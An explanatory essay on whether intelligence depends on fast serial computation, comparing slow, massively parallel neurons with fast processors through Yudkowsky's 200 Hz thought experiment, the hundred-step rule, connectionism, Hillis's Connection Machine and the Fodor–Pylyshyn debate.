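# Does Intelligence Need Fast Serial Computation? Slow Neurons, Fast Processors and AI Forecasts

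## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

Brains and computers both combine very large numbers of small operations, but at very different speeds. A neuron, the kind of cell that handles signals in the brain, sends at most a few hundred electrical pulses a second, while the processor in an ordinary computer goes through billions of cycles. Yet for most of the history of computing, only brains could recognise a face, hold a conversation or plan a journey. Computer scientists, neuroscientists and people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn different lessons from this about how far intelligence depends on fast serial computation, which means doing many things quickly one after another, and how far a machine can get by doing many things at once.

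Suppose an engineer has to build a mind from parts that can each act at most 200 times a second. She can use as many parts as she likes and connect them however she likes, but the mind has to keep up with the world. It has to duck when someone throws a stone, and answer when someone asks it a question. Evolution did roughly this job, though it looks close to hopeless by the habits of ordinary programming.

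In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter on how one might design a general AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) imagined slowing computers down. He wrote that if modern computers ran at "200Hz instead of 2GHz" (200 cycles a second instead of two billion), they too would need a hundred trillion processors to do anything interesting in real time. He reasoned that whatever a brain does in under a second takes fewer than 200 sequential operations, so it can get much done in that time only by doing a great deal in parallel at each step.

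Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in late 2008 in a debate, later published as a book, with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might overtake people. He now put it more strongly, writing that a computer running at 200 Hz would have to resort to "absurdly massive parallelism" to get anything done in real time. In 2002 he had treated parallelism as something slow neurons made necessary. By 2008 he suspected that the brain's parallelism was mostly stored lookups, and that a correctly designed midsize computer cluster could think at a much higher serial speed than a person while using less total parallel computing power. The 200 Hz case does not establish this further claim, because slow parts could force a designer into massive parallelism even if faster parts would not let her do without most of it.

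### Depth, width and the two kinds of speed

A neuron receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. In the simplest picture, it adds up the signals and, when the total passes a threshold, fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along an output fibre to the synapses of further neurons. Real neurons do more than add, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, but the simple picture is enough for counting. He estimates that the human brain has a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, or about a thousand synapses per neuron.

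A processor is the chip that carries out a program's instructions. A clock signal synchronizes its parts, and the clock rate is the number of cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Neurons share no such clock. The 200 Hz in the thought experiment is the maximum rate at which any one neuron can fire, and treating it as a clock rate is a convenient simplification.

A few more terms describe how a computation is structured, whatever the hardware. A serial step is an operation that cannot start until the one before it has finished. The depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of serial steps. Its width is the number of operations that run at the same time, and its total work is the total number of operations.

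Baking bread shows why it helps to distinguish depth from width. Suppose a loaf takes four hours and goes through five stages (mixing, a first rise, shaping, a second rise, baking). Each stage must finish before the next can start, so the depth is five. A thousand bakers with a thousand ovens can make a thousand loaves side by side, which gives a width of 1,000 and total work of 5,000 stages. The first loaf still takes four hours, which is the bakery's latency, the time needed to produce one result. Its throughput, the number of results it produces in a given time, is 250 loaves an hour. Hiring more bakers raises throughput but doesn't reduce latency. To make a loaf in one hour, the bakery would need faster yeast or a recipe with fewer stages.

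Computers show the same split. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that throughput is the more sensible measure for discussing what AI systems can do. It calculates that the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that runs about 1.755 billion cycles a second and can deliver roughly 990 trillion arithmetic operations a second, can perform about 564,000 operations per cycle. A chip of this kind therefore gets most of its throughput from doing many operations at once, and the processor in the thought experiment, which takes one step at a time, is an idealisation. The idealisation is useful because it puts all of the machine's advantage into speed.

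### What the numbers come to

At 200 Hz, a serial step takes five milliseconds, so 100 steps fit into half a second. At 2 GHz, a cycle takes half a nanosecond, so a processor that completes one step per cycle can do a billion steps in the same time. The table compares a brain's hundred trillion synapses, each working at the 200 Hz limit, with one idealised processor.

| | 100 trillion synapses at 200 Hz | One processor at 2 GHz |
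|---|---|---|
| Time for one serial step | 5 milliseconds | 0.5 nanoseconds |
| Greatest depth in half a second | 100 | 1 billion |
| Width | 10^14 | 1 |
| Events or operations per second | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^9 |

On these figures, the processor can go ten million times deeper than the brain in the same time, but the brain gets through ten million times as many events in total, because it is a hundred trillion times wider and only ten million times slower.

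All of the inputs are approximate. Ben Houston (2002), then a student of cognitive science and neuroscience, wrote in a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky's draft that some neurons reach about 1,000 spikes a second. At that rate, half a second would allow 500 steps, and the processor's lead in depth would shrink to a factor of two million. That lead is still so large that the correction changes little.

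The number of events per second is much less certain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* describes a way to estimate it by treating the brain as a network and counting how many signals its connections carry each second. (TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer moves information around a large graph.) Multiplying a hundred trillion synapses by 200 signals per second gives 2 × 10^16 synaptic events per second. This is an upper bound under the assumptions of the case, because it requires every synapse to carry signals at the limiting rate all the time.

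A synaptic event is also not the same thing as a computer operation, and estimates of the computing power that would match a brain depend on how finely one copies it. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much calculation a computer needs to do the retina's job, then scaled that up to about 100 trillion calculations a second for the whole brain. His figure assumes a fairly coarse copy, in which a few hundred thousand calculations a second replace a few hundred neurons, and he allowed that a finer one would need more, maybe a lot more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took 10^17 operations a second as the upper bound, enough to simulate every neuron individually. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* drew on four methods and conversations with more than 30 experts. It judged that 10^15 floating-point operations a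 second (FLOP/s, the usual unit for counting arithmetic in AI), a twentieth of the upper figure for synaptic events, would more likely than not be enough, given the right software.

Bostrom's upper bound is a thousand times Moravec's estimate. All of these figures measure throughput, and a machine could reach any of them with a few fast parts or many slow ones. They don't show how long the chains of sequential steps in the computation have to be.

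The count should also include the time a signal takes to travel, because a step cannot begin until its inputs arrive. Yudkowsky put the top speed of a nerve fibre at 150 metres a second. At that speed a signal covers 75 centimetres in one five-millisecond tick, so in principle any neuron could reach any other within about a tick. In a cluster of computers, a signal between distant parts takes many ticks of a much faster clock. Houston thought one tick was too low an estimate for the brain, since signals usually pass through several neurons on the way, and suggested at least five. A processor can manage a billion steps in half a second when the data it needs are close by, but far fewer if it has to send each intermediate result across a room.

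Yudkowsky pointed out that this trade works in only one direction. A fast computer can give up some of its speed to imitate many parts working at once, but a brain can't turn its many parts into speed. A 2 GHz processor takes ten million steps in the time a slow part performs one action, so it can do the work of ten million slow parts by handling them in turn. Ten million such processors could cover all hundred trillion synapses if each event took only one step and memory could supply the data fast enough. Yudkowsky considered the memory condition the harder one for the computers of 2002. Extra neurons, however, cannot speed up a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before.

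On a job that splits up perfectly, ten million processors at 200 Hz would match the throughput of one at 2 GHz. Yudkowsky's figure is much larger: a hundred trillion slow processors, the number of synapses in a brain. By using it, he assumed that anything "interesting" takes a brain's worth of work, but the processors' slowness alone does not imply that.

### Three questions in one case

The engineer's commission combines three separate questions: whether slow, parallel hardware can be intelligent at all, whether fast serial hardware could do the same things with less total work, and whether some intelligent tasks need great depth on any hardware. Brains show that slow, parallel hardware can be intelligent, but the other two questions remain open.

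Human brains show that slow parts can make up a mind when they are joined by a hundred trillion of the right connections. An engineer who had the same parts but didn't know how to connect them would still have most of the work to do, and the example of the brain doesn't guarantee that she could find the right connections by adding more parts.

The brain is weaker evidence than it seems of how much total computation intelligence needs. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* describes proposals for building AI that begin by counting the brain's operations per second, on the ground that this is "the only amount of computing power that we know is actually sufficient". That amount may not be necessary, however. A fast processor that works through the brain's synaptic events one at a time saves no work, because it performs all the same events in a different order. To save work, it would need a different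 method that reaches the same result through a longer chain of steps but with fewer operations in total. Evolution could not try such methods because it never had gigahertz parts. Since the brain is a single design made under a severe speed limit, we can't tell from it how much of its activity a designer without that limit could leave out.

It is even harder to tell from brains whether some tasks need great depth. If a person recognises a face in half a second and the 200 Hz limit holds, about 100 steps are enough for recognising faces. But people also think for longer, and an hour at 200 Hz has room for 720,000 steps in a row. (A 2 GHz processor runs through that many cycles in less than half a millisecond.) If someone spends the hour on a proof, an observer can't tell whether they needed a chain of roughly that length, with each idea depending on the one before, or did a long series of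 shallow searches that a brain with more neurons could have run in parallel and finished in a minute.

In 2002, Yudkowsky held that human cognition may be massively parallel at the lower levels while its overall flow is serial. Houston answered that cognition is quite parallel at all levels, apart from a few bottlenecks such as speech. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the overall flow is serial, people might think that way because the problem requires it or merely because they have only one mouth and a narrow focus of attention. A differently built mind would face the same long chain of serial steps only in the first case.

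The depth of a task does not determine the total work it requires either. A fast machine might do a task with much less work than a wide machine, even if the wide machine could also finish in a few steps. Serial speed would then be useful but not essential. If a task has a long chain of steps that no method can shorten, extra width cannot replace speed, and the engineer with the 200 Hz parts cannot avoid making her client wait.

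## Why slow hardware seems unable to think

Suppose the engineer shows her 200 Hz parts to a programmer who knows nothing about brains. He has spent his career writing instructions for machines that carry them out one after another, and he tells her the project is hopeless. His argument goes like this:

1. The mind has to recognise a familiar object in a fraction of a second, say half a second.
2. A part that acts at most 200 times a second can take only 100 steps in that time.
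3. Every program he knows of that even attempts the task takes millions of steps.
4. So a mind made of such parts cannot recognise objects in time.

Brains do recognise objects with parts of roughly that speed, so the argument must be wrong somewhere, but its premises are easy to believe. In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo gives the example of a professional tennis player, who follows a serve of up to 160 miles an hour, moves into position and hits the ball back within a few hundred milliseconds. Even at 1,000 basic operations a second, Luo's figure for neurons, only a few hundred operations can happen one after another in that time. Luo also points out that engineers program computers by writing a sequential flow of instructions. Someone trained that way will naturally think of a hard task as a long list of steps.

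### One thing at a time

The programmer could also point to how thinking feels. People doing a sum in their heads or planning a route seem to take one step, look at the result and then take another.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell turned this impression into a scientific claim in *Human Problem Solving*, an article on the state of their theory in 1970. They had spent some fifteen years writing programs that solved problems and comparing them with people who solved the same ones. They concluded that the human problem-solving system operates "essentially serially", with elementary processes that take tens or hundreds of milliseconds each. Its short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and it needs five or ten seconds to store a new symbol in long-term memory. At these speeds, it can carry out at most about 50 elementary processes in half a second, and perhaps only two or three.

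One of Simon and Newell's test problems was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits to the other nine letters. Simon and Newell estimated that a serial processor testing five assignments a minute would need a month, yet many people finish in ten minutes or less. They work on whichever column has the fewest unknowns. The right-hand column is 5 + 5, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over. In another column, O plus E gives O, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9. The people who solved the puzzle filled in the letters in nearly the same order, and Simon and Newell took this as evidence of a serial system with a small short-term memory.

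Simon and Newell found more evidence in chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had observed that players follow one line of moves until they can judge the position it leads to, then return to the start and try another. A program called MATER searched more efficiently by keeping a list of promising positions and moving between them, but people can't hold such a list in their heads. Simon and Newell knew of no laboratory behaviour that looked like rapidly searching separate parts of a problem at the same time.

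This is good evidence about deliberate thought, but much weaker evidence about the underlying hardware. People find T before E because E depends on T, and a massively parallel machine that used the same column rule would fill in the letters in the same order. The order does show that people aren't testing all 362,880 assignments at once. Simon and Newell had also tested the theory in detail only on chess, logic and letter puzzles. Part of their data came from people thinking aloud, and a person can speak only one thought at a time, even if other mental processes are running in parallel.

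They accepted that the first stages of seeing and hearing work in parallel. But they rejected the inference that later stages of perception do too, because researchers had described or designed serial systems with the same abilities. Such a system shows that a serial process can do the job, but not that it could do it in half a second with parts as slow as neurons.

Simon and Newell's theory counts against the programmer in one respect. Their early program, the Logic Theorist, searched about 50 branches to find its harder proofs, whereas trying every possibility would have meant examining so many cases that the count would run to hundreds or thousands of digits. Simon and Newell inferred that a slow serial processor can solve hard problems if it searches selectively. They estimated that people get through only about ten states of knowledge a minute, so a problem with a few thousand possible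 states is effectively infinite for anyone who searches it blindly. A known program may therefore take millions of steps because it uses a poor method.

Later work has kept the serial bottleneck but placed it on top of a parallel system. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) cites three well-known findings as signs of the bottleneck: people respond late to a signal that closely follows another, often miss a second target shown just after one they noticed, and can hold only a few items in working memory. The paper proposes that a serial, symbol-handling system works alongside a distributed, parallel one. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a standard model of the mind that selects one deliberate act per cycle, while much of the processing behind each choice runs in parallel. It calls the loop that runs on this parallel base a "virtual serial machine", a phrase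 from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Some builders of AI systems have reached a similar view from practice. Soar, a decades-old academic project to build the components of general intelligence in software, runs largely on a single processor core. In *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, scijones (2024) writes that developers could speed up parts of the code by running them in parallel, but that some serial bottleneck seems both unavoidable for complex decisions and humanlike.

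The serial part of thought also carries very little information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculated that an expert typist produces ten bits a second, because they type ten characters a second and English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit. They found similar rates in tasks from memorising cards to solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, while the senses take in at least a billion bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the figure of ten contested, but still puts the serial stage of cognition at only tens of bits a second. Even if that stage handled 50 bits a second, the senses would still take in 20 million times as much. Bits measure information, not operations, so the ratio can't show how much computation people are unaware of. But it suggests that introspection is a poor way to find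 out how many things a brain does at once.

### Two meanings of "steps"

The programmer's argument fails because its second premise is about depth, while its third is about total work, which includes operations that do not depend on one another.

It is easy to confuse total work with depth on a machine that does one operation at a time. A job with total work W and depth D, run on p units that each perform one operation per tick, needs at least W/p ticks, because the units can do only p operations per tick. It also needs at least D ticks, because adding units cannot shorten the longest chain. If no unit sits idle while an operation is ready for it, and signals take no time to travel, W/p + D ticks are enough. With one processor, p is 1 and the running time is W. Two programs with the same total work then take equally long, even if one has a depth of 20 and the other a depth of a million, so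 a programmer who only times programs on such a machine never sees the difference.

In a simple form of recognition, a machine describes an image by 1,000 numbers, called features, and compares it with a million stored patterns of 1,000 numbers each. For each pattern, it multiplies every feature by the corresponding stored number and adds up the products. The pattern with the highest total is the best match. This requires a billion multiplications, which take half a second on a 2 GHz processor that does one per cycle. The additions take about another half second if they need separate cycles.

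Now give the job to 200 Hz units, with as many as it needs:

- A billion units do all the multiplications in one tick.
- Other units add the 1,000 products for each pattern in pairs, leaving 500 numbers, then 250, and so on. After ten ticks there is one total per pattern.
- The million totals then meet in a knockout tournament in which the larger of each pair goes through. Since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, this takes 20 ticks.

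That makes 31 ticks, or 155 milliseconds. A billion units may sound extravagant, but the brain has about 100,000 times as many synapses.

The count leaves out the time needed to deliver the image's features to a million patterns. If the number of copies can only double at each tick, delivery adds 20 ticks and the total rises to 51, or 255 milliseconds, which is still within the half-second limit. Neurons could be faster. According to Luo, the average neuron has about 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing connections, so a feature could reach a million places in two ticks. If the strengths of a neuron's synapses represent a stored pattern, the neuron can weight and add its 1,000 inputs in about one tick instead of 11. The whole job then takes about 23 ticks, or 115 milliseconds. Neural signals are noisy, with a precision of about one part in 100 at best, but Luo calculates that averaging 100 neurons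 with independent noise improves this to about one in 1,000. This requires many more neurons but hardly any more time.

*100-Step rule*, a forum post by a reader of Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence*, works towards the same point. It is named after the rule that a quick mental act has time for only about 100 neural steps in a row. The reader had taken the book to argue that 100 steps were too few for such a big calculation, then noticed that activity branching from neuron to neuron could reach the whole brain within that limit. If every active neuron set off three new ones, activity could reach a hundred billion neurons in 24 steps. But it could do so without computing anything useful, and recognising real objects is harder than comparing lists of numbers, because objects turn, move and look different as the light changes. The matching example shows only that a job can involve a billion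 operations without needing many steps in a row.

The programmer's intuition is right about other jobs. Suppose a machine starts with a number, scrambles it by a fixed rule, scrambles the result, and continues for a million rounds. If there is no shortcut, each round can't start until the one before it finishes. At 200 Hz and one round per tick, the job takes 83 minutes, no matter how many units the machine has. A 2 GHz processor that completes one round per cycle takes half a millisecond. In the comments on *hard takeoff*, a post from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, one reader made the same distinction, writing that with billions of small processors, 200 Hz is fine unless the algorithm needs more than 100 serial steps.

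| Job | Total work | Depth | One processor at 2 GHz | Unlimited units at 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match 1,000 features against a million patterns | About 2 billion | 31 | 1 second | 155 milliseconds |
| Add up a million numbers | About 1 million | 20 | 0.5 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| Scramble a number a million times, with no shortcut | 1 million | 1 million | 0.5 milliseconds | 83 minutes |

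Replacing total work with depth in the programmer's third premise would not be enough, because a familiar method can have far more depth than the problem requires. Programmers usually add up a million numbers with a loop that adds each number to a running total, which makes a chain of a million steps. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one total remains, reduces the depth to 20. Complexity theorists study which problems resist this kind of shortening. To rule out slow hardware, the programmer would have to show that no method of recognising objects, known or unknown, has a depth of 100 or less. His experience can't show that, since he has had little reason to look for shallow methods.

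### A biologist looks at a processor

A biologist on a planet without computers could make the same mistake in the other direction. She has studied many brains, and all of them use a vast number of synapses at once to recognise an object. When she first sees a single 2 GHz processor, which does one thing at a time, she concludes that it could never recognise anything.

She should be counting total work, but she is counting how many parts work at once. That number is a fair guide to what a brain can do, because all the parts she knows are slow. But the processor is fast enough to do all the multiplications in the matching example one after another, with one unit where the slow machine used a billion.

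She would be right about a job with enough total work. If every synapse in a brain worked at the 200 Hz limit for half a second, a processor that handled one synaptic event per cycle would need 58 days to get through them all. But she doesn't know that recognition needs all those events, and the programmer doesn't know that it needs a long chain of steps. Each has assumed that the task requires what the machine they know does well.

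### What failing to see a method shows

Neither observer can see how it would work, so both conclude that it cannot. The strength of that inference depends on how likely they would be to see a method if one existed.

Suppose the programmer starts out thinking it equally likely that 200 Hz parts can and cannot recognise objects. If they can't, he is certain to find no method. If they can, he might still fail to find a method, with probability q. After he has looked and found nothing, the probability he gives to the task being impossible should be 1/(1 + q). This is 91 per cent if he would miss a workable method only one time in ten, so his doubt deserves to be taken seriously. If he would miss one nine times in ten, the probability is 53 per cent, and he has learned almost nothing from the search.

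People miss short methods even for simple problems. Simon and Newell describe a tennis club arranging a knockout tournament for 109 players with as few matches as possible. Comparing every possible draw would be hopeless. But each match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players must be eliminated, so every draw has 108 matches. Someone who estimated the work from the obvious method would have arrived at a figure far too high, with no warning that it was wrong.

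For the programmer and object recognition, q should be high. He has practised on machines that hide the difference between work and depth, and a design for a billion slow units looks nothing like the programs he writes. He also has trouble writing object recognition programs for fast machines. As late as 2008, Yudkowsky wrote in *hard takeoff* that people did not understand how to use their existing computers efficiently for intelligent thinking. A person who can't write a good recogniser for a 2 GHz processor would fail to think of one for 200 Hz parts whether or not it was possible, so his failure is weak evidence about what the parts can do. The evidence would be much stronger if many people experienced with parallel machines had searched for years for a shallow method and found none, or if someone could identify a chain of dependent steps that every method must contain.

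## The view that massive parallelism is enough

Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts as the programmer. He reasoned that since brains do recognise objects in time, a method with only about 100 steps in a row must exist. He thought the slowness of neurons was useful because it let theorists discard many proposed explanations of the mind before testing them.

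He and his colleague Dana Ballard set out this approach in a 1982 article, *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*. They observed that cognitive scientists had based their explicit models almost entirely on conventional serial computers, and proposed massively parallel networks instead. McClelland (1988) traces the term "connectionist models" to this article and a 1981 article by Feldman. Connectionists explain thinking as the joint activity of many simple units, and hold that a system's knowledge lies in the connections between them.

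Feldman, Fanty and colleagues called this limit the "hundred-step-rule" in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). Their examples were naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun, which people can do in about half a second. The best AI programs of the day needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general.

The figure of 100 steps is approximate. If an act takes 300 milliseconds and each neuron needs ten milliseconds, there is time for only 30 steps in sequence. Both figures are so far below a million that the choice between them hardly affects the argument.

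Rumelhart and James McClelland (1986) gave the rule a central place in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume collection that became the connectionists' standard reference. They asked readers to imagine slowing a conventional AI program down by a factor of a million. They thought it unlikely that a single neuron computes anything much more complex than one instruction in a digital computer, and doubted that anyone could write an interesting program in even 1,000 such instructions. They concluded that the brain "succeeds through massive parallelism", and suggested that the brain's power might come from the scale of that parallelism.

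The step count strongly supports the first of these claims but gives much less support to the second, because a brain with slow parts would need a great many of them whatever the source of its power. Rumelhart and McClelland also limited the argument to what people do in a few hundred milliseconds, which in their view included perception, most memory retrieval, and much of language and intuitive reasoning. They accepted that symbolic theories might still adequately describe some more complex phenomena.

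### Feldman's other limits

A limit on depth alone allows unlimited width, which makes some problems too easy. For example, a network could detect straight lines in an image in a single step if it had one unit for every possible pair of points, with all the units working at once and each responding when a line joins its pair. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) points out that a unit for every pair would therefore require a million times a million, or 10^12, units, while the brain has only about 10^11 neurons. Counting each pair once halves the number of units, but that is still five times the number of neurons in the brain.

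Feldman (1984) had already listed this limit on units, along with the limit on steps, in a one-page statement, *Computational Constraints from Biology*. He added two more limits: each unit connects to fewer than √N others, where N is the total number of units, and adult brains have relatively little capacity to rewire themselves.

A designer has too few units to use a separate one for every object at every position in view, so she has to share them by letting combinations of units stand for things. A group of 100 units that are each either on or off has 2^100 possible patterns, or about 10^30, which Feldman considered far more than the number of concepts anyone needs. A million such groups would use only a thousandth of the brain's neurons.

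For 10^11 units, the limit on connections is about 316,000 each. Feldman estimated the actual number at 10,000. That is a tiny fraction of the brain's units, so a design in which every unit connects directly to every other is impossible, but it is enough to spread a signal quickly. Rumelhart and McClelland calculated that if every cortical neuron had 1,000 connections, any two neurons would be at most four synapses apart. That is a best case, because nearby neurons share many of their neighbours and most connections in the brain are short. Even so, the brain has far more connections per unit than the electronics of the time. According to Feldman and colleagues, it was quite unusual for an element on a conventional chip to feed even six others. At six connections each, a signal would need at least 15 steps to reach 10^11 units.

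The brain also cannot build a special circuit for each new sentence it hears, because new fibres grow too slowly. Feldman thought that adults must store long-term memories by changing the strength of existing connections, and doubted that even this could happen quickly. The pathways for understanding a sentence must therefore exist before the brain hears it.

Neurons also send each other very little information. Feldman estimated that a neuron firing 100 spikes a second can send a message of about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. That is too little to describe a horse, so most of the information has to be in the pattern of connections between neurons.

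Together, these limits rule out running a program in the ordinary way. A conventional computer has an interpreter, which repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and carries it out. Feldman judged that an interpreter built from neurons would be too slow by many orders of magnitude. In 1984 he had expressed deep reservations about any theory of the mind that depends on central control, data structures or symbol manipulation.

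### A network that settles

Feldman and colleagues illustrated the alternative with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that viewers see in one of two orientations. Their network had 26 units and 138 links. Some units stood for the orientation of a corner, others for judgements such as "A is closer than E", and two for the cube as a whole. Units for the same reading excited one another, and rival units inhibited one another. On every round, each unit added up its positive and negative inputs and passed on its new activity level. If something tipped one corner towards the second reading, the change spread through these links until the whole network switched over.

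They described a similar network for ambiguous words. "Bob threw a ball" activates the units for propelling and for a sphere. Adding "for charity" strengthens the unit for a dance, which weakens the unit for a sphere and leaves "propel" without a suitable object. The network then settles on a different reading of the sentence without a central program comparing the two.

Settling takes time, however, because each round depends on the activity levels left by the previous one, which makes each round a serial step. Rumelhart and McClelland imagined a system whose basic operations included settling into the best overall interpretation, and built higher-level theories on top. Under the hundred-step rule, a designer has to count every round inside that operation. A small network that needs 1,000 rounds to settle breaks the rule, just as a long program does.

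### Hillis's puzzle

Danny Hillis, then a doctoral student at MIT, approached parallelism through computer hardware. In *The Connection Machine*, Hillis (1985) asked why a person can glance at a Picasso and describe it as a group of people and horses, when a program for the same job would keep the fastest computers busy for days. He calculated that computers had more capacity than brains, contrary to the first explanation he considered. A brain with 10^10 neurons, each switching at most 1,000 times a second, performs up to 10^13 switching events a second. A large computer with 10^9 transistors, each switching up to 10^9 times a second, could perform 10^18.

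Hillis put the computer's lead over the brain at 10,000 times, but his own figures give 100,000. He blamed the computer's poor performance mostly on the division between processor and memory, which dated from when the two used different technologies. The processor was busy but took up only two or three per cent of the silicon. Nearly all the rest was memory, and a program used only a few locations at any moment. Hillis wrote that the actual number of events was therefore less than a tenth of one per cent of the theoretical total.

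That does not solve the puzzle on his numbers. A tenth of one per cent of 10^18 is 10^15, still 100 times his figure for the brain. To match the brain, the computer's hardware would have to be active only 0.001 per cent of the time. "Less than a tenth of one per cent" is compatible with that, but Hillis gave no figure so low.

A better answer is to count synaptic events instead of spikes. Hillis counted a neuron's spike as one event, though it reaches thousands of synapses and has a separate effect at each. Feldman's figures of 10^11 neurons, 10,000 connections per neuron and 100 spikes a second give 10^17 synaptic events a second.

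| What is counted | Events per second |
|---|---|
| Brain, by neuron (Hillis) | 10^13 |
| Computer, if every transistor switched all the time (Hillis) | 10^18 |
| Computer, with a tenth of one per cent in use | 10^15 |
| Brain, by connection (Feldman's figures) | 10^17 |

On the last count, the working computer is 100 times behind the brain. The real gap was probably wider, because a chip needs many transistors to do one multiplication, while a synapse weights a signal by itself. Idle hardware and a generous way of counting transistors together then explain much of the puzzle. Hillis also gave a cause unrelated to hardware, which was that nobody fully understood the algorithms of thinking. Programmers who didn't know what to compute could not have solved that problem by keeping every transistor busy.

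His remedy was a machine made of up to a million small cells, each with its own processor and memory. In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2024), he said he called it a connection machine because he wanted it to simulate connected networks, of neurons and of concepts. With one cell for each point of a million-point image, the machine can average every point's four neighbours in four rounds of communication, doing four million additions in the time a serial machine takes to do four.

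Another of Hillis's examples illustrates the depth of a parallel method. To find the shortest path from A to B in a network, the machine labels A with 0 and every other point with infinity. On each round, every point except A takes the lower of its current label and one more than the smallest label among its neighbours. Finite labels spread outwards from A, and the first one to reach B gives the length of the path. Each point in Hillis's network has about 100 random links, and almost any two points lie within three links of each other, so three rounds are usually enough, however many labels change at once. If the same points stood in a single line a million long, the method could take a million rounds, with nearly all the machine's cells idle in each round.

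### Answers from memory

In *On Intelligence* (2004), Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to brain research, drew a different lesson from the rule. He argued that a brain has no time to compute its answers in 100 steps, so it retrieves them from memory. When the reader in *100-Step rule* objected that activity could reach the whole brain in that time, Hawkins replied that a million parallel processors would still have only 100 instructions each, and that nobody can calculate much in 100 instructions. He wrote that his point was that brains are not computers, and added that the argument was around long before he used it.

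In his reply, he underrates what parallel processors can do. The matching example from the previous section handles a million patterns in only 31 steps. This matching is also a form of memory retrieval, so retrieving and computing are not really alternatives.

Feldman described a simple version of such retrieval, based on work by Lokendra Shastri. A routine for ordering wine needs the taste of the main course, so it activates the units for "ham" and "has-taste". One intermediate unit receives signals from both, becomes active and switches on "salty". This takes a few steps, and it would take no more if the network also stored the tastes of 10,000 other foods.

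Memory cannot fully replace computation, because a brain can't store an answer for every situation. A grid of 100 black or white dots can show about 10^30 different pictures, while Feldman estimated that the brain has only 10^15 connections. People recognise pictures they have never seen, so the brain has to find a similar case and adjust for the differences, which also takes steps. Hawkins's account works best for familiar situations, where most of the computation was done long ago. The half-second limit applies to using knowledge, and the rule doesn't restrict the number of serial steps that go into learning it, which may have taken years.

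### Whether speed is only a matter of implementation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended the older theory that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, roughly as proofs operate on formulas. Their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* replied that the hundred-step rule has no bearing on this theory, because the speed of a process depends on its physical implementation, which the theory does not specify. In their view, the rule excludes only the "absurd" idea that brains implement the mind in the same way as electronic computers implement programs.

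They pointed out that a conventional computer is itself highly parallel at the electrical level. Most programs on the DEC VAX, a common machine of the time, ran serially, yet each clock pulse set off activity across much of the device. Measuring the circuits would reveal little about whether the program was serial. They argued that, for the same reason, someone who knows how long neurons take to fire can't work out how fast a mental algorithm will run without a theory of how neurons carry out its operations.

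Fodor and Pylyshyn also replied that nobody was certain the firing of neurons was always the event to count, since chemical processes in a neuron's input branches run on many different timescales. They added that a symbolic system can do many things at once, and cited Hillis's Connection Machine as a serious proposal for organising symbol-processing in parallel. One of the machine's main original purposes was to search a network of concepts such as "apple" and "red".

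The last reply is correct, so connectionism does not follow from the hundred-step rule. A theorist who accepts the rule can still believe in symbols, provided the symbolic system runs many steps in parallel and few in sequence. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also claimed that the rule "excludes nothing". *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) gives a counterexample. One way to add two numbers is to take 1 from the second and add 1 to the first, repeating this until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million steps. Most people can do the sum in under a second, so they must be using another method.

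Chater and Oaksford accepted that the limit might be ten or a hundred times looser than connectionists supposed. Even a limit a hundred times looser would allow only 10,000 steps, far too few for the counting method. The method would need a process in the brain that completes each step in about a microsecond, a thousand times faster than neurons, which act in milliseconds.

Their example rules out one method of addition but doesn't refute symbolic theories. The school method of adding digits column by column and carrying also works on symbols, and it needs only about seven rounds for seven-digit numbers, well within the limit. Chater and Oaksford also made a wider, practical challenge to defenders of symbolic programs, which typically took millions of machine operations. They asked for a version that ran in 100 steps on brain-like hardware, and noted that programmers would already be using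 one if it were easy to find. This is a fair demand, but the millions are total operations, and some of them might run in parallel.

The 100-step limit also depends on what counts as one step. In his lecture notes, the philosopher Ron Mallon compares the neural step to pressing "print" on a computer, which is one step for the user and a great many for the machine. If a neuron performs many operations in sequence each time it fires, 100 neural steps could contain a much longer serial computation. Operations performed at the same moment, such as weighting 10,000 inputs, add to the total work but barely affect depth. To fit a chain of a million operations into 100 neural steps of five milliseconds, each neuron would have to complete 10,000 operations in sequence per step, at half a microsecond each. If each neuron performed ten operations in sequence, the limit would rise only to 1,000. Experiments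 that time the brain's response to images check the number of steps more directly, but the argument so far needs only a rough figure.

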